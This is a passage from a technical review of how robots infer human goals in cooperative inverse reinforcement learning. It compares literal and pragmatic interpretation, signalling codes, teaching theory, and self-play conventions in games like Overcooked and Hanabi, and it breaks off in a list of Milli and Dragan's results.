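Malik and colleagues conclude that teaching matters a great deal and makes the pair less vulnerable to human mistakes, and the first two rows support this. The evidence for pragmatic interpretation is weaker. A pedagogic human did just as well with a literal robot that expected perfect rationality as with either pragmatic robot, and did worse only with a literal robot that expected mistakes. Good teaching was therefore often enough by itself in this task. A second experiment gave similar results with a wider range of human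 behaviour, including a habit of waiting too often.

The simulated teachers sometimes took actions that did not help make the dish. In a version where the only possible dishes were soup and a sandwich, the robot began by preparing meat. The pedagogic human then prepared tomatoes if she wanted soup and did nothing if she wanted a sandwich. Doing nothing wastes a turn, but preparing meat or bread would have been more likely to confuse the robot, since both are also used in the soup. The pair made the right dish every time, while literal pairs failed up to half the time in tasks of this kind.

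### A pilot study with twelve people

Malik and colleagues ran a small pilot study to see whether real people would do anything like this. Twelve people, most with a technical background, cooked with two virtual robots. They were told that one was a "student" that expected teaching and the other an "observer" that would watch them do the task as well as they could. Participants worked with each robot four times, with between two and five possible recipes and two turns to finish the dish.

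Across all tasks, the student robot was slightly more successful, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). It did significantly better with five recipes, but there was little difference with two, three or four. Ten of the twelve participants preferred the student robot. Many said they had behaved in much the same way with both robots. One reported that, with both, she chose ingredients to rule out the wrong recipes as fast as possible.

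Such comments fit the claim that people teach without being asked. However, the participants knew which robot was supposed to be a good student, which may have affected how they behaved and how they rated the robots. Malik and colleagues call the study very preliminary and note that a two-turn task may have made teaching unusually easy.

### A ceiling on what a literal robot can learn

Lazarski and Fisac make the strongest recent case for pragmatic robots. They argue that a literal robot can be so sure of the wrong goal that nothing the human does will correct it, even if she never makes a mistake. Lazarski had presented the same limit and the same way around it a few months earlier, in a Princeton undergraduate thesis (Lazarski 2026, in *One Step to Alignment*).

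One example is a building task with two possible shapes, each made of four blocks. An L needs three blocks in a stack and one at the side. An upside-down T needs two in a stack and one on each side. The human places the first block, which gives the robot no information about the shape because both shapes need it. The robot puts the second on top, which also fits both shapes. The human then places the third block at the side or on top, and the robot places the fourth. The players earn 1 point for each of the last two blocks that belongs in the shape and lose 1 for each that doesn't.

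| Human's block | Robot's block | Reward if she wants a T | Reward if she wants an L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side | Side | 2 | 0 |
| Side | Top | 0 | 2 |
| Top | Side | 0 | 2 |
| Top | Top | −2 | 0 |

A literal human who wants a T always puts her block at the side. If she wants an L, it makes no difference to her which of the two remaining blocks she places, so she chooses at random. This has the same structure as the example with goals A and B. If the robot starts with a belief b in the T and sees a block at the side, Bayes' rule gives

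b / (b + ½(1 − b)) = 2b / (1 + b)

This is the highest belief in the T that a literal robot can reach after her move. The formula already assumes a human who never errs, so making her more rational cannot raise it. At b = 1/2 the formula gives 2/3, as in the first round of reasoning above.

The robot adds a second block at the side only if its belief in the T is above 1/2, and that belief cannot reach 1/2 when b is below 1/3. Suppose b is 0.2 and the human wants a T. If she puts her block at the side, the robot's belief rises only to 1/3. It then expects 2/3 of a point from another block at the side and 4/3 from a block on top, so it chooses the top and completes an L. If she puts her block on top, the robot becomes certain that she wants an L and completes one by adding a block at the side. She gets an L either way, and Lazarski and Fisac call such a robot incorrigible in the short term,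 meaning that the human has no way to correct it in time.

The ceiling depends on how many options the human passes up. If k actions are best for her true goal, and the same k are among m that are best for the other goal, the robot's belief in the true goal can rise to

mb / (mb + k(1 − b))

With k = 1 and m = 10, a starting belief of 0.2 could rise to 0.71, and a literal robot would build the T. The limit also applies per action. In the block example, each comparable choice would double the odds in favour of the T, so a literal robot that began at 0.2 would favour the T after three choices. But the human has only one informative move before the robot finishes the shape.

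### Why a pragmatic robot builds the right shape

A pragmatic robot expects the human to anticipate how a literal robot would respond. Lazarski and Fisac assume this imagined literal robot is itself noisily rational, so it sometimes places the wrong block. They call this robot's reliability parameter β<sup>R</sup> and the human's β<sup>H</sup>.

With b = 0.2 again and β<sup>R</sup> = 1, the literal robot completes an L only 66% of the time after a block at the side, because it treats an L as the human's likely but not certain goal. After a block on top, it treats that goal as certain and completes an L 88% of the time. A human who wants an L can expect 1.32 points if she starts at the side and 1.76 if she starts on top, so she now has a reason to prefer the top, even though the two blocks are equally useful for building the shape. If she wants a T, she can expect 0.68 points from the side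 and −0.24 from the top, so she chooses the side.

A fully rational human would thus always choose the side for a T and the top for an L. A pragmatic robot that accounts for this can infer her goal with certainty from one move. It then builds the right shape however low a probability it first gave the T, as long as that probability was above zero.

The argument works only if the imagined literal robot sometimes makes mistakes. If it never did, someone who wanted an L would get it whichever block she placed, and her choice would carry no signal. The more reliable the robot is, the smaller the difference between her two options, and the more rational she must be to act on it. The table shows how large β<sup>H</sup> must be for someone who wants an L to choose the top block 99% of the time.

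| Starting belief in the T | β<sup>R</sup> | Advantage of the top, in points | β<sup>H</sup> needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.44 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 0.069 | 67 |
| 0.2 | 10 | 0.0025 | 1,800 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.017 | 270 |

Lazarski and Fisac call this the exponential regime. When b is below 1/3 and β<sup>R</sup> is large, β<sup>H</sup> must grow faster than exp(κβ<sup>R</sup>), where κ = 2(1 − 3b)/(1 + b). This requirement does not apply when b is 1/3 or more, because the literal robot would respond to a block at the side by building a T at least half the time, and someone who wants an L has a strong reason to avoid that. A very small β<sup>R</sup> also causes trouble, because the imagined robot then acts almost at random whatever the human does, so her choice again makes little difference to her.

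Nobody chooses between blocks over a difference of 0.0025 of a point, so the argument is a weak description of how people think in exactly the cases where the literal robot does worst. But a designer can set β<sup>R</sup> to a moderate value, and Lazarski and Fisac mostly use 1. They also reply that people don't need to make these calculations. A pragmatic robot responds differently to the two blocks, so a person who has learned what each one means can always get the shape she wants. Such knowledge wouldn't help her with the literal robot. However, a person who wants an L and hasn't learned the convention may put her block at the side and get a T, which is the main worry of those who want robots to interpret actions literally.

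### When one round is enough

The human in this example loses no points by signalling, because her block at the side is a correct part of the T and her block on top is a correct part of the L. In either case the pair can still earn the full 2 points, the same as if the robot had known the goal from the start. Lazarski and Fisac call this zero-cost pedagogy.

They define a game as action-separable if it has this property and if, in the limit where both the human and the imagined literal robot are fully rational, no two goals share a best action. The block task meets both conditions as long as the robot's starting belief rules out neither shape.

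Their main theorem is that, in an action-separable game, one round of reasoning produces an optimal pair of policies. The short proof starts from the fact that the human's first action identifies her goal, so the robot can act with full knowledge of it from then on. That action doesn't reduce the reward, so the pair gets as much as two players who both knew the goal from the start. No pair of policies could do better, so neither player could gain by changing policy alone. The human and the robot can stop reasoning after the fourth step, in which the robot anticipates the teaching, because further rounds would not increase the reward.

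This means that finding the solution takes little computation. The algorithm checks each combination of a goal, a human action and a robot action to see whether any action is best for two goals or reduces the pair's reward. If so, it reports that the game is not action-separable. If not, it returns a list matching actions to goals, which the robot uses to interpret the human's actions. The long planning problem that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues and Malik and colleagues had to solve reduces to a choice about the present step, followed by ordinary planning with a known goal.

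Lazarski and Fisac tested all this only in the block task, with two shapes and two placements. They left out other moves, such as putting a block far from the rest, because these would be very unlikely whichever shape the human wanted. The players were simulated, so the results cannot show whether people would come to see a block at the side as a request for a T.

The definition also excludes many games, because an action-separable game needs at least as many actions as goals. If the block task had a third possible shape, at least one placement would have to stand for two shapes, and the robot would still be unsure after seeing it. Lazarski and Fisac call this split leverage and leave it to future work, along with a version of their algorithm that would resolve the uncertainty over several steps. The office supplies game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues does not meet the definition, because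 the human sometimes had to give up reward to teach and had three actions for infinitely many values of θ.

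## The view that actions can carry a code for any utility function

A sequence of moves can distinguish far more goals than the single move on which Lazarski and Fisac's method relies. With five possible moves, there are 25 sequences of two and almost 10 million sequences of ten, and the rules of a CIRL game don't require a sequence's meaning to relate to the task. Hadfield-Menell's boldest claim for signalling depends on this freedom. The claim is that when the task leaves the human indifferent among several actions, she can use them as symbols to specify θ in as much detail as she likes.

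Hadfield-Menell made the claim in his interview with Filan, who had suggested that a human with a keyboard could type out her reward function and leave the rest to the robot. Hadfield-Menell called this a communication equilibrium. Typing relies on a language that people already share, but he argued that moves in a maze would also work.

### Spelling out a reward function in a maze

In his example, some squares of a maze are good and others are bad. The robot watches the human move around and must then act in a similar maze. If the training run doesn't affect her utility, all moves are equally good for her, so she can use them as letters of an alphabet.

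Suppose the maze has 100 squares and each has one of eight reward levels. Three bits (binary digits) are enough to pick one of eight levels, so the whole reward function takes 300 bits. If the human uses only left and right, as 0 and 1, she needs 300 moves. If she can also go up, go down or stay where she is, each move carries log₂5 ≈ 2.32 bits, and 130 moves are enough. With sixteen reward levels, she would need 400 bits, or 173 moves using all five actions.

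She needs fewer moves if the robot already has a good idea what to expect. Hadfield-Menell mentioned Huffman coding, a standard method that gives likely messages short codewords and unlikely messages long ones. Suppose each square has a 90% chance of being neutral, and the other seven levels are equally likely. The average information in a square then falls from 3 bits to 0.75, and she can describe a typical maze in about 33 moves.

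An expert demonstration carries far less information than actions that encode the utility function. In the grid experiment, the demonstration shows only which of the 100 squares is best, so it conveys log₂100 ≈ 6.6 bits, however long it lasts.

### What a symbol costs

These figures assume that all moves cost the same. If one costs more, the human has a reason to use it rarely, and that makes her messages longer. Suppose left is free and right loses her 1 point. If she goes right in a share p of her moves, each move carries at most

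−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. The table shows what this means for a message of 300 bits.

| Share of moves to the right | Bits per move | Moves needed | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 300 | 150 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 640 | 64 |
| 1% | 0.08 | 3,700 | 37 |

She can save points by taking longer, but delay also reduces the value of later rewards. At the discount factor of 0.9, a reward 130 moves away is worth about a millionth of the same reward now, so nobody would take that long to send a message. At 0.999, it keeps 88% of its value. A complete description of θ therefore makes sense only before a long deployment, and even then she should start with the squares that matter most.

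The points a human loses by signalling don't determine which code the players will use, however. In the office supplies game, a human with θ = 0.1 strongly prefers staples. Suppose the robot reverses the natural code, making 90 staples when it sees two paperclips and 90 paperclips when it sees two staples. She loses 1.6 points by making paperclips, but her total is 81.2, against 10.8 if she makes staples. Her best response is to follow the reversed code. The natural code would have earned her 82.8, so the reversed one is slightly worse, but neither player can gain by abandoning it alone.

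### When the robot uses a different code

Hadfield-Menell himself raised the main objection to the code, which is that the human and the robot must first agree on one of countless ways to translate preferences into moves. He joked that he had turned the original difficulty into a "preference specification specification problem", and doubted that this was any safer.

He told Filan that if the human encodes by one rule and the robot decodes by another, there is no limit to how badly the robot may behave. In many codes, a small change would make the robot minimise the human's utility. The maze code is one of them. Suppose the levels run from 0 to 7 in binary, and the robot reads left as 1 and right as 0 when the human means the opposite. Every digit flips, so level 7 (111) becomes level 0 (000), and in general level k becomes 7 − k. The robot then heads for the worst square in the maze, even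 though it received all 300 bits without random error.

Missing a single move can also cause large errors. Suppose the first two squares have levels 3 and 4, which are 011 and 100. If the robot misses the first digit, it decodes the first square as 111 and the second as 00 followed by some other digit. It mistakes two middling squares for one of the best and one of the worst, and it misreads every later square because the digits are still shifted by one place.

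Engineers have good remedies for random errors. If the human repeats each left or right move three times and the robot goes by the majority, an error rate of 5% per move falls to 0.7%, though the message grows from 300 moves to 900. But repetition doesn't help when the human and the robot disagree about what left means, because the robot will misinterpret all three copies.

Mistakes in a demonstration tend to do less harm than mistakes in a code. Demonstration assumes that people can act roughly in line with what they want, and Hadfield-Menell argued that their mistakes then tend to be related to how much reward those mistakes lose. In the noisily rational model with β = 2, a person is about 400 times as likely to choose the best action as one that is worse by 3 points, but only 1.2 times as likely when the difference is 0.1. Most of her mistakes therefore lose little reward, and a robot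 that learns from them doesn't go far wrong. Slips in the code are not related to their effects in this way. An error in the first digit of a level changes the reward by 4 and an error in the last digit changes it by 1, but she is equally likely to make either.

Hadfield-Menell described this as a tension between how much information a signal can carry and how robust it is. The bound he claimed for demonstrations is theoretical and holds only to the extent that people act roughly in line with their preferences. Demonstrations are still preferable to a code where the robot could do serious harm and nobody can check the code beforehand.

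### Many perfect codes and no reason to pick one

In 1969, the philosopher David Lewis studied the problem of agreeing on a code. *Reinforcement learning in signaling game* (Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès, 2011) describes his signalling game, in which a sender sees the state of the world and sends a signal, and a receiver sees only the signal and chooses an act. In the simplest version, each state has one right act, and both players earn 1 point if the receiver chooses it. The signals have no meaning at the start. Hadfield-Menell's maze fits this pattern, with θ as the state, the human's moves as the signal and the robot's later behaviour as the act.

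A perfect code gives each state its own signal. *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* (2025) describes the two perfect codes for two states and two signals. Signal 0 can stand for state 0 and signal 1 for state 1, or the other way round. With n states and n signals, the sender has n choices for the first state, n − 1 for the second and so on, which makes n! perfect codes. For eight states there are 40,320.

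Hofbauer and Huttegger (2008), in *Feasibility of communication in binary signaling games*, write the players' average score as

(1/n) · tr(PQ)

P is a table of the signals the sender uses in each state, and Q is a table of the states the receiver infers from each signal. The trace, tr, adds up the diagonal of their product, so it counts the states the receiver infers correctly.

Suppose each player independently picks a perfect code at random. For any state, there is a 1 in n chance that the receiver's code maps the sender's signal back to that state, so on average the receiver gets one of the n states right, for a score of 1/n. The receiver could do as well by guessing without any signal. When n is 2, the receiver gets either both states right or both wrong.

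The players may also fail to use the signals at all. Economists call messages that don't directly affect payoffs "cheap talk", and Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's standard model of it always has an equilibrium in which the messages carry no information. Such equilibria exist even when the players want exactly the same thing, as in Hofbauer and Huttegger's two-state game, where they give a score of 1/2. The players in Hadfield-Menell's lava example are in an equilibrium of this kind.

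### Finding a code by trial and error

If the players can play many times, they may find a code without planning one. Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès analyse a simple way of learning. The sender has an urn for each state, which starts with one ball for each signal, and the receiver has an urn for each signal, which starts with one ball for each act. In each round, both draw a ball from the relevant urn, do what it indicates and put it back. If the receiver's act is right, each adds another ball of the same kind to the urn they drew from, so choices that have worked become more likely.

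According to *Evolution of signalling systems with multiple senders and receivers*, Argiento and co-workers proved that this process leads to a perfect code with probability 1 when there are two equally likely states. Neither player needs to understand that they are communicating.

With more states, learning can stall. Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès prove that the players' expected score rises on average and converges, but not always to the maximum. Suppose there are three states, A, B and C, and three signals. The sender comes to use signals 1 and 2 for A, and signal 3 for both B and C. The receiver always gets A right but has to guess between B and C, so they score 2/3 on average. If the sender tries signal 2 for B, the receiver takes it to mean A. If the receiver interprets signal 2 as B, it gets some cases of A wrong. Either change alone lowers their score, although the two together would lead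 to a perfect code.

Evolution can get stuck at the same point. Pawlowitsch (2008), in *Why evolution does not always lead to an optimal signaling system*, shows that a population can remain where two signals stand for one event or two events share a signal. The outcome can be much worse in larger games. Hofbauer and Huttegger describe cases in which one state uses all but one of the signals, and all the other states share the remaining signal. With n states, the players then succeed 2/n of the time, which is 2% for 100 states.

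Two states can also be a problem if one is much more common. Suppose one of two preferences accounts for 90% of cases. A receiver who always assumes the common preference scores 0.9, and has no reason to listen as long as no more than 90% of senders use the same code. In a slightly simplified version of this game, Hofbauer and Huttegger find that occasional experiments can move the population out of this state, provided receivers experiment at a rate at least (2p − 1)² times that of senders, where p is the probability of the common state. For p = 0.9, that ratio is 0.64. Receivers who sometimes respond to signals give senders a reason to settle on one code, but senders who experiment too much keep mixing the codes up. For a robot, this would mean occasionally acting on what a signal might mean even when its prior strongly favours one answer.

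Simulations of populations whose members learn signals from their parents support the same conclusion. *Minimal Requirements for the Emergence of Learned Signaling* reports that many of these simulations stall, but fewer do when learners make more errors.

None of this helps much in the original CIRL game, where the robot never sees the reward and so can't tell which of its interpretations were right. Even if it could tell, it would have to misunderstand the human many times first, and some of those mistakes could be serious.

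### Codes that teaching theorists call collusion

Computer scientists who study teaching have encountered codes of this kind and ruled them out. In their models, a learner must identify a concept from a known list. Each concept is a set of items, and the teacher shows the learner some items, each labelled as belonging or not belonging to the concept being taught. The researchers want to know how few of these examples are enough. In *Optimal Collusion-Free Teaching*, Kirkpatrick, Simon and Zilles (2019) describe a way to cheat, which they call collusion. The teacher and learner number the items and concepts in advance, and the teacher shows item 5 to convey concept 5, regardless of what the item and concept are.

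Most researchers in the field use a definition that Goldman and Mathias proposed in 1996. It requires that the teacher's examples be true of the concept, and that a learner who has reached the right concept from those examples keep it when given further true examples. *Tournaments, Johnson Graphs, and NC-Teaching* (2022) explains that a learner should not drop a guess when the data support it even more strongly.

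The maze code would fail a similar test. After the human has encoded her rewards, a further step towards the best square is good evidence of what she wants, but the robot would decode it as another digit.

The rule still allows teaching to be very efficient. Suppose a person likes either exactly one of 100 dishes or none of them. In the oldest model of teaching, the examples must rule out every other possibility, so someone who likes none has to reject all 100 dishes. In recursive teaching, a later model by Zilles and co-workers, the examples only have to rule out the possibilities that are no easier to teach. A person who likes one dish names it, and a person who likes none can stay silent. Nobody needs more than one example, and the learner will not be misled if it later hears that the silent person dislikes the soup.

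Kirkpatrick and colleagues found the method that needs the fewest examples of any the rule permits, called no-clash teaching. It requires only that no two concepts each fit the other's teaching examples. If two did, a learner who saw both sets of examples at once would have to stick to two different answers. If no two do, at most one concept can fit everything the learner has seen and also have all its own teaching examples among what the learner has seen, so the learner can safely choose that concept if there is one.

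They illustrate it with four items and the concepts {1, 2}, {2, 3}, {3, 4} and {4, 1}. For each concept, the teacher shows only the first item listed. Item 1 belongs to both {1, 2} and {4, 1}, but the learner takes it to mean {1, 2}, because a teacher with {4, 1} in mind would have shown item 4. So one example is enough, whereas the oldest model needs two. The meanings that Fisac and colleagues' reasoning gives to actions 1 and 2 pass the same test, since nobody who wants A would take action 2.

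Even under the collusion rule, the players need a convention, because the teacher could just as well show the second item in each pair as the first. If the teacher shows the first and the learner expects the second, the learner sees item 1 and guesses {4, 1} when the answer is {1, 2}. The guess is still half right, because the example was true and the learner chose a concept that fits it. True examples therefore limit the damage when conventions differ, much as demonstrations do in Hadfield-Menell's comparison.

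Theorists have also asked how the number of examples in no-clash teaching compares with the VC dimension, which measures how varied a list of concepts is and governs how many random examples a learner needs. The VC dimension of the four pairs above is 2. According to *The No-Clash Teaching Dimension is Bounded by VC Dimension* (2026), the number of examples in no-clash teaching never exceeds the VC dimension, but *On Collusion-Free Teaching in Planar Graphs* (2026), which appeared some months later, still describes the question as open.

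### Conventions that only machines share

A designer might try to avoid trial and error with people by letting programs work out a code among themselves. In self-play, a program learns a game by playing with copies of itself. Self-play has produced excellent players of chess and Go, but in cooperative games the copies can settle on conventions that nobody else knows.

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, provided early evidence of this. They used a simplified version of *Overcooked*, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen. The cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, and deliver it in a dish for 20 points. Both cooks know what earns points, so the game tests only how well they coordinate.

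Two of their agents had trained only with other agents, one in self-play and the other as part of a changing group. A third had trained with a model of human play, which the researchers built from 12 to 17 recorded games between people in each kitchen. Sixty people then each played with one of the three agents in five kitchens. Overall, the agent trained with the human model scored significantly better than either of the others. It was ahead in three kitchens and roughly level with the better of the other agents in two.

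The other agents' habits help explain the result. In a kitchen with two pots, the self-play agent used only the top one and waited there for soup while the person filled the bottom one. In a ring-shaped kitchen, the agents usually expected everyone to go round in the same direction and kept colliding with people until the people gave way. Carroll and colleagues also mention agents that had learned the card game Hanabi, in which players give one another hints. These agents used the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the newest card was playable, which no person would guess.

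The differences were smaller with real people than with simulated ones. Carroll and colleagues suggest that people learned the agents' habits during play and worked around them. A user might learn a robot's private code in the same way, but only if the user can see the robot's mistakes and those mistakes do little harm.

A designer who computes an optimal pair of policies for a CIRL game faces the same problem, because the real user doesn't know the code that the simulated human used.

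### Training without arbitrary choices

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, looked for a way to train agents that would work with strangers. Their example is a game in which two people who can't communicate each choose one of ten levers. If they choose the same lever, each gets its reward, which is 1 point for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. Nothing distinguishes the nine, so people who try for the full point match only one time in nine and average 0.11 points. They should both choose the 0.9 lever, because it is the only one that stands out. An agent trained in self-play never learns to do this, since it can always match itself on one of the nine.

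In other-play, an agent also trains with a copy of itself, but the training program randomly relabels the interchangeable parts of the game for each player. A convention such as "always choose the third lever" then stops working, so the agent has to find a policy that doesn't depend on the labels.

The researchers tested the method on Hanabi, where the players see each other's cards but not their own and can score up to 25 points together. They relabelled the five colours because these are interchangeable. They also tried an extra training task, in which the agent predicted whether its cards were playable.

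| Training method | Score with its training partner | Score with a separately trained agent |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play with card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Other-play with card prediction | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The self-play agents achieved nearly perfect scores with their own partners but scored close to zero with other agents trained by the same method. Other-play removed most of this difference with almost no loss in score.

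Other-play also improved results with human partners. Twenty members of a board game club, who knew Hanabi but were not experts, each played one game with an other-play agent and one with a strong self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the first and 9.15 with the second. The other-play agent did better with 15 of the 20 decks and worse with three. The study was small, and the paper describes it as preliminary.

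Some private conventions survived. One agent used a hint of any colour to mean that its partner should play the fifth card. Relabelling the colours did not affect this convention, because every colour had the same meaning.

In a Lewis game with interchangeable signals, other-play would be safe but useless, because random relabelling would leave the signals with no meaning and the players would score 1/n. Other-play therefore cannot keep the capacity of Hadfield-Menell's code while removing the need for agreement. If actions carry different reward penalties, however, both players can tell them apart, just as they can pick out the 0.9 lever. They could, for example, use the action with the smallest penalty for the most common preference. Unequal penalties reduce the amount of information a code can carry, but they also let strangers base a code on those differences.

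Agents that all use other-play can still fail to agree. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, show that several incompatible policies may be equally good by other-play's standard, and that it has no consistent way to choose between them. They add a tie-breaking rule and prove that the result is optimal. But the rule is arbitrary and everyone must share it, which is what other-play was meant to avoid. They conclude that the formal problem does not capture the original aim.

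### Practising with many conventions

Later researchers have mostly prepared agents for a range of conventions instead of seeking one that everybody would choose. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) introduced CoMeDi, a method that trains an agent with a deliberately varied set of partners. In the ring-shaped *Overcooked* kitchen, it was the only method tested that scored above the average for people paired with an expert human. The convention that ordinary self-play would have produced matched people's behaviour in only about half of the situations where conventions differed.

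Training in varied environments may also discourage private conventions. Carroll and colleagues speculated that an agent trained in many kitchens would need more general habits, closer to those of people. Jha and colleagues later found that self-play across many kitchens made agents better partners for humans.

Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, find that training in varied environments is not enough to stop agents from forming private conventions. In one of their tasks, two agents earn a reward only if both go to the same one of two goals and stay there. Agents trained in self-play with many arrangements of the goals coped well with new arrangements but did worse with new partners. Private conventions also formed in *Overcooked*. When an agent stood below a pot, facing left and holding an onion, some of the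 self-play agents tended to go left and others turned to the pot.

Their method uses these differences. They first train a group of self-play agents in many kitchens, and keep early, unskilled versions as well as the finished ones. A new agent then learns to work with all of them. It also practises predicting what will happen next, which depends partly on what its partner will do.

In a test, 73 people played in two kitchens with this agent and five others. It scored significantly higher than the others, although it had never trained in either kitchen and most of them had. The participants also rated it the most adaptable and the least frustrating.

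These results suggest that a robot can learn to cope with conventions it has never encountered, at least when it knows what its partner is trying to achieve. This is harder in a CIRL game, where the robot has to learn θ, because a message it has decoded wrongly may look just like a correct message from someone with unusual preferences. A misunderstanding in *Overcooked*, by contrast, soon leads to a collision or a missing soup.

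## The view that the robot should read actions literally

A robot can also misunderstand a person simply by being wrong about whether she is teaching. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, start from the fact that a robot seldom knows this. Some people teach and others just do the task, so any fixed assumption will be wrong for some of them. Milli and Dragan ask which mistake does less harm, and conclude that a literal robot is the safer choice. They disagree with Fisac and colleagues, who want robots to interpret actions pragmatically.

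Their example is a robot that knows it may walk on pavement and must learn from a demonstration whether it may also walk on grass. If grass is fine, a literal human is equally likely to take either route, while a pedagogic human always takes the grass to show that it is allowed. If the robot starts with even odds that grass is fine and then sees someone take the pavement, a literal robot lowers its belief to 1/3, and a pragmatic robot lowers it to zero.

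Either robot can be wrong about her. A literal robot watching a pedagogic human concludes too little, but it can still learn from a second demonstration. A pragmatic robot watching a literal human concludes too much, and under Bayes' rule no later evidence can raise a belief of zero. (A model that allows for human error would soften this, because the belief would then be small rather than zero.)

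### A ranking from best responses

Milli and Dragan prove a general result about these mismatches. Let U(H, R) be the average payoff when the human follows policy H and the robot follows policy R. They construct four policies in order:

- H<sub>0</sub>, the literal human, can be any policy at all;
- R<sub>0</sub>, the literal robot, is the best response to H<sub>0</sub>;
- H<sub>1</sub>, the pedagogic human, is any policy that does at least as well with R<sub>0</sub> as H<sub>0</sub> does;
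- R<sub>1</sub>, the pragmatic robot, is the best response to H<sub>1</sub>.

The ranking follows in three steps. No robot does better with H<sub>0</sub> than R<sub>0</sub>, so replacing R<sub>0</sub> with R<sub>1</sub> cannot help a literal human. By construction, H<sub>1</sub> does at least as well with R<sub>0</sub> as H<sub>0</sub> does. And no robot does better with H<sub>1</sub> than R<sub>1</sub>. Together these give

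U(H<sub>0</sub>, R<sub>1</sub>) ≤ U(H<sub>0</sub>, R<sub>0</sub>) ≤ U(H<sub>1</sub>, R<sub>0</sub>) ≤ U(H<sub>1</sub>, R<sub>1</sub>)

The two mismatched pairs are first and third in this chain, so a pragmatic robot with a literal human never gets a higher payoff than a literal robot with a pedagogic human, whatever the task. The payoff can be the reward the pair earns or the robot's chance of identifying θ. The proof also works at deeper levels of reasoning, where the pragmatic robot is replaced by one that assumes the human reasons one level deeper than they do.

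### What the theorem assumes and leaves open

The theorem requires the robot to respond perfectly to the human it expects. The human need not be rational, as long as she does at least as well with the literal robot when she teaches as when she doesn't.

A human who tries to teach a literal robot can still do worse than one who doesn't try. Suppose there are two goals and two demonstrations, and a literal human gives the right demonstration 95% of the time. The literal robot's belief in her true goal is then 0.95 after the right demonstration and 0.05 after the wrong one. Milli and Dragan note that researchers typically model a teacher as choosing each demonstration with probability proportional to the exponential of that belief. But e<sup>0.95</sup> is only about 2.5 times e<sup>0.05</sup>, so this teacher gives the right demonstration just 71% of the time. She does better than the literal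 human only if the belief is multiplied by about 3.3 or more before taking the exponential.

The theorem also doesn't determine how large the gaps between the four payoffs are. All four could be equal, or any one of the three steps could account for the whole difference.

A more serious limitation is that the two mismatched pairs contain different people. The pair with the literal robot may do better only because its human is a better teacher, and a designer can't choose the human. She can choose the robot, so she needs to compare what each robot earns with the same person. A pragmatic robot loses something when the human is literal and gains something when she is pedagogic:

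loss = U(H<sub>0</sub>, R<sub>0</sub>) − U(H<sub>0</sub>, R<sub>1</sub>)

gain = U(H<sub>1</sub>, R<sub>1</sub>) − U(H<sub>1</sub>, R<sub>0</sub>)

If a share q of people teach as the model predicts, the pragmatic robot is better on average when q is greater than loss / (loss + gain). The theorem proves that neither the loss nor the gain is negative, but it does not establish which is larger. It justifies the literal robot for a designer who cares only about the worst case, because the pragmatic robot has the lowest payoff in the ranking. A designer who cares about the average needs to know q and the sizes of the loss and gain.

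### The four pairings in the block task

These gaps are easy to calculate in Lazarski and Fisac's block-building task. A T needs both remaining blocks at the side, and an L needs one at the side and one on top. The robot starts with a 0.2 probability that the person wants a T, which here is also the true share of people who want one. The figures below are calculated from the published payoffs, and neither paper reports them.

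| Pair | Reward if she wants a T | Reward if she wants an L | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal human, pragmatic robot | 2 | 1 | 1.2 |
| Literal human, literal robot | 0 | 2 | 1.6 |
| Pedagogic human, literal robot | 0 | 2 | 1.6 |
| Pedagogic human, pragmatic robot | 2 | 2 | 2.0 |

With this starting belief, the literal robot always completes an L, so it earns 1.6 with either human and teaching has no effect. The pragmatic robot takes a block at the side to mean that the human wants a T. A literal human who wants an L puts her block at the side half the time and then gets a T, which is why the literal human averages 1 with this robot.

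The pragmatic robot's loss and gain are both 0.4. If a share q of people teach, it earns 1.2 + 0.8q on average, which is more than 1.6 only if q is above one half.

These results depend on how the players break ties. The literal human who wants an L has two equally good placements, and the calculation assumes she picks one at random. If she always chose the side, the pragmatic robot would misread her every time and average only 0.4.

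The pedagogic human also faces ties. The calculation breaks them as Lazarski and Fisac do, by assuming she imagines a literal robot that sometimes errs. If she broke ties at random instead, a robot that expected this would learn nothing from her block, and all four pairings would earn 1.6.

The robot's starting belief also matters. The next table uses the same tie-breaking rules and the same assumption that this belief matches the true share of people who want a T.

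| Starting belief in the T | Literal robot, either human | Pragmatic robot, literal human | Pragmatic robot, pedagogic human | Share of teachers needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.90 | 1.05 | 2.00 | 89% |
| 0.1 | 1.80 | 1.10 | 2.00 | 78% |
| 0.2 | 1.60 | 1.20 | 2.00 | 50% |
| 0.3 | 1.40 | 1.30 | 2.00 | 14% |

When hardly anyone wants a T, the literal robot is seldom wrong, and the pragmatic robot mainly risks failing people who want an L. Almost everyone would have to teach to justify using the pragmatic robot. When 30% of people want a T, the literal robot fails often enough that the pragmatic one would be justified if one person in seven taught. When more than a third want a T, the two robots behave identically, because the literal robot also infers a T from a block at the side.

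### Tests on demonstrations by people

Milli and Dragan tested the two robots on an existing set of human demonstrations. These came from *Showing versus Doing*, in which Ho, Littman and colleagues recruited sixty people online to steer a figure across a grid of coloured tiles. Reaching the goal earned 10 points. Each of three colours was either safe or deducted 2 points per step, giving eight possible reward functions. One group earned points for their own route. The others were told that another person would watch the route and use it on a different grid, and that they would receive that person's points as a bonus.

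Milli and Dragan gave these routes to a literal robot and a pragmatic one. Both began with equal belief in all eight reward functions and guessed the one they found most likely at the end. The pragmatic robot expected a teacher who maximises

r + κ · (change in the literal robot's belief in the true reward function)

at each step, where r is the ordinary reward and κ sets how much she cares about teaching.

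With people who were just doing the task, the literal robot identified the reward function more often, as the theorem predicts. With people who were trying to show it, the pragmatic robot should have done better, but it did slightly worse. From most to least accurate, the order was:

1. literal robot, people showing;
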